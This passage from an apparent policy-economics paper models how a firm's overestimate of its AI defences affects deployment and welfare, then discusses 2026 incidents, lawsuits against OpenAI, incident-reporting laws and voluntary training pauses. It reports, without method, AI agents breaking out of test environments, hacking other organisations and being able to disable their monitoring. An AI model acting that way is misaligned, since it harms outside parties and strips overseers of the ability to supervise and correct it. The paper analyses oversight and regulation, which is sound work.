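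Choi's financial-services case shows the effect such a mistake can have. Suppose defence is only half as effective as the formula assumes, so each unit of spending counts as half a unit in the breach probability.

| Situation | Defence per unit | Deployment | Breach probability | Firm's profit | External harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence works as the firm believes | 0.58 | 1.84 | 0.63 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
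| Half as well, and the firm does not know | 0.58 | 1.84 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 3.56 | −2.53 |
| Half as well, and the firm knows | 0.24 | 1.53 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 3.42 | −2.25 |

A firm that overestimates how effective its defence is keeps spending and deploying as before, and both it and outsiders lose more than it expects. The best cap falls from 0.26 to zero. Any deployment by such a firm reduces welfare once its defence is less than about 80 per cent as effective as it believes.

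Liability doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on the firm to judge correctly how well prevention works. If the firm overrates its defence by a factor of two, charging it for all external losses leads to welfare of −0.31 instead of the first-best 0.14.

Correcting the mistake helps overall. A firm that learns how poor its defence is will deploy less, but it will also spend less on defending each unit, because it now expects the spending to buy less protection. The knowledge is worth about 0.13 to the firm and 0.14 to outsiders. The firm therefore has some reason to test its own defences, but it will tend to test too little because it ignores the benefit to outsiders. Outside evaluators can be useful by informing the firm, even if a regulator never acts on their reports.

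It is hard to know how far this applies to developers in general, because the public incidents are those in which defences failed, and nobody publishes a comparable list of attempts that safeguards stopped. The assumption that a firm knows its own defence therefore holds only partly, at best. It is probably more accurate for known problems, such as stolen passwords, than for what a new model may do during its first test.

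### Incidents as evidence of effort

Some of the 2026 incidents harmed other organisations, but they resemble near misses compared with the catastrophes that lawmakers fear. Regulators can learn more about a firm's effort from near misses than from a clean record. If Bonta's count of about 80 is right, they could use such incidents to compare companies or track one company over time, long before any catastrophe.

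Regulators get this evidence slowly and through the developers. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond public information and withholding the full set of incidents. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and has published detailed reports.

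Illinois will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists loss of control of a system among the events developers must report. A deadline speeds up reports of incidents a developer has noticed but does little about those it never detects, and a developer that monitored less would have less to report.

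A developer's disclosures can also be used against it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Developers that expect this may investigate less, and Figueroa and colleagues suggest leniency to address that problem. Leniency would suit a company that reports a fault as soon as it finds it, but it would be a mistake to extend it to one that waits until outsiders notice.

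The incidents therefore weaken the objection to penalties that disasters are too rare to reveal a firm's effort, but they strengthen the objection that the firm controls much of the record. A regulator would learn more from random inspections of test logs than from the number of incidents a developer reports, since a high number can reflect either poor defences or good monitoring.

### Pauses that no regulator ordered

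Developers have also slowed down when no law required it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in August in some training of its latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said in September, after another incident, that it was pausing most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that the results of internal safety tests had led OpenAI to shelve a model it had planned to release in October.

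Delay hurts companies that compete to release the best model, so these pauses are better evidence of private incentives than a published promise would be. They also fit the example of the mistaken firm, which cut deployment by 17 per cent without any regulation when it learned that its defence was half as effective as it had thought. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, after the July attack, OpenAI also said it would isolate its test environments better and invest significantly more in controls. This is more encouraging than the example, in which the firm spent less on defence per unit.

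These developers therefore don't fit the case in Choi's model where a firm buys no defence, because their own losses from an incident are large enough to affect what they do. But a firm can care about its own losses and still ignore most of the harm to others, and we can't tell from the pauses how much of that harm the companies took into account.

They also don't show what the companies would have done if nobody had been watching. By September, state attorneys general were investigating, legislators were discussing new laws and customers were reading about the attacks. Developers may have been cautious partly because they expected regulation. In that case, they might be less careful if Congress made clear that no rule was coming.
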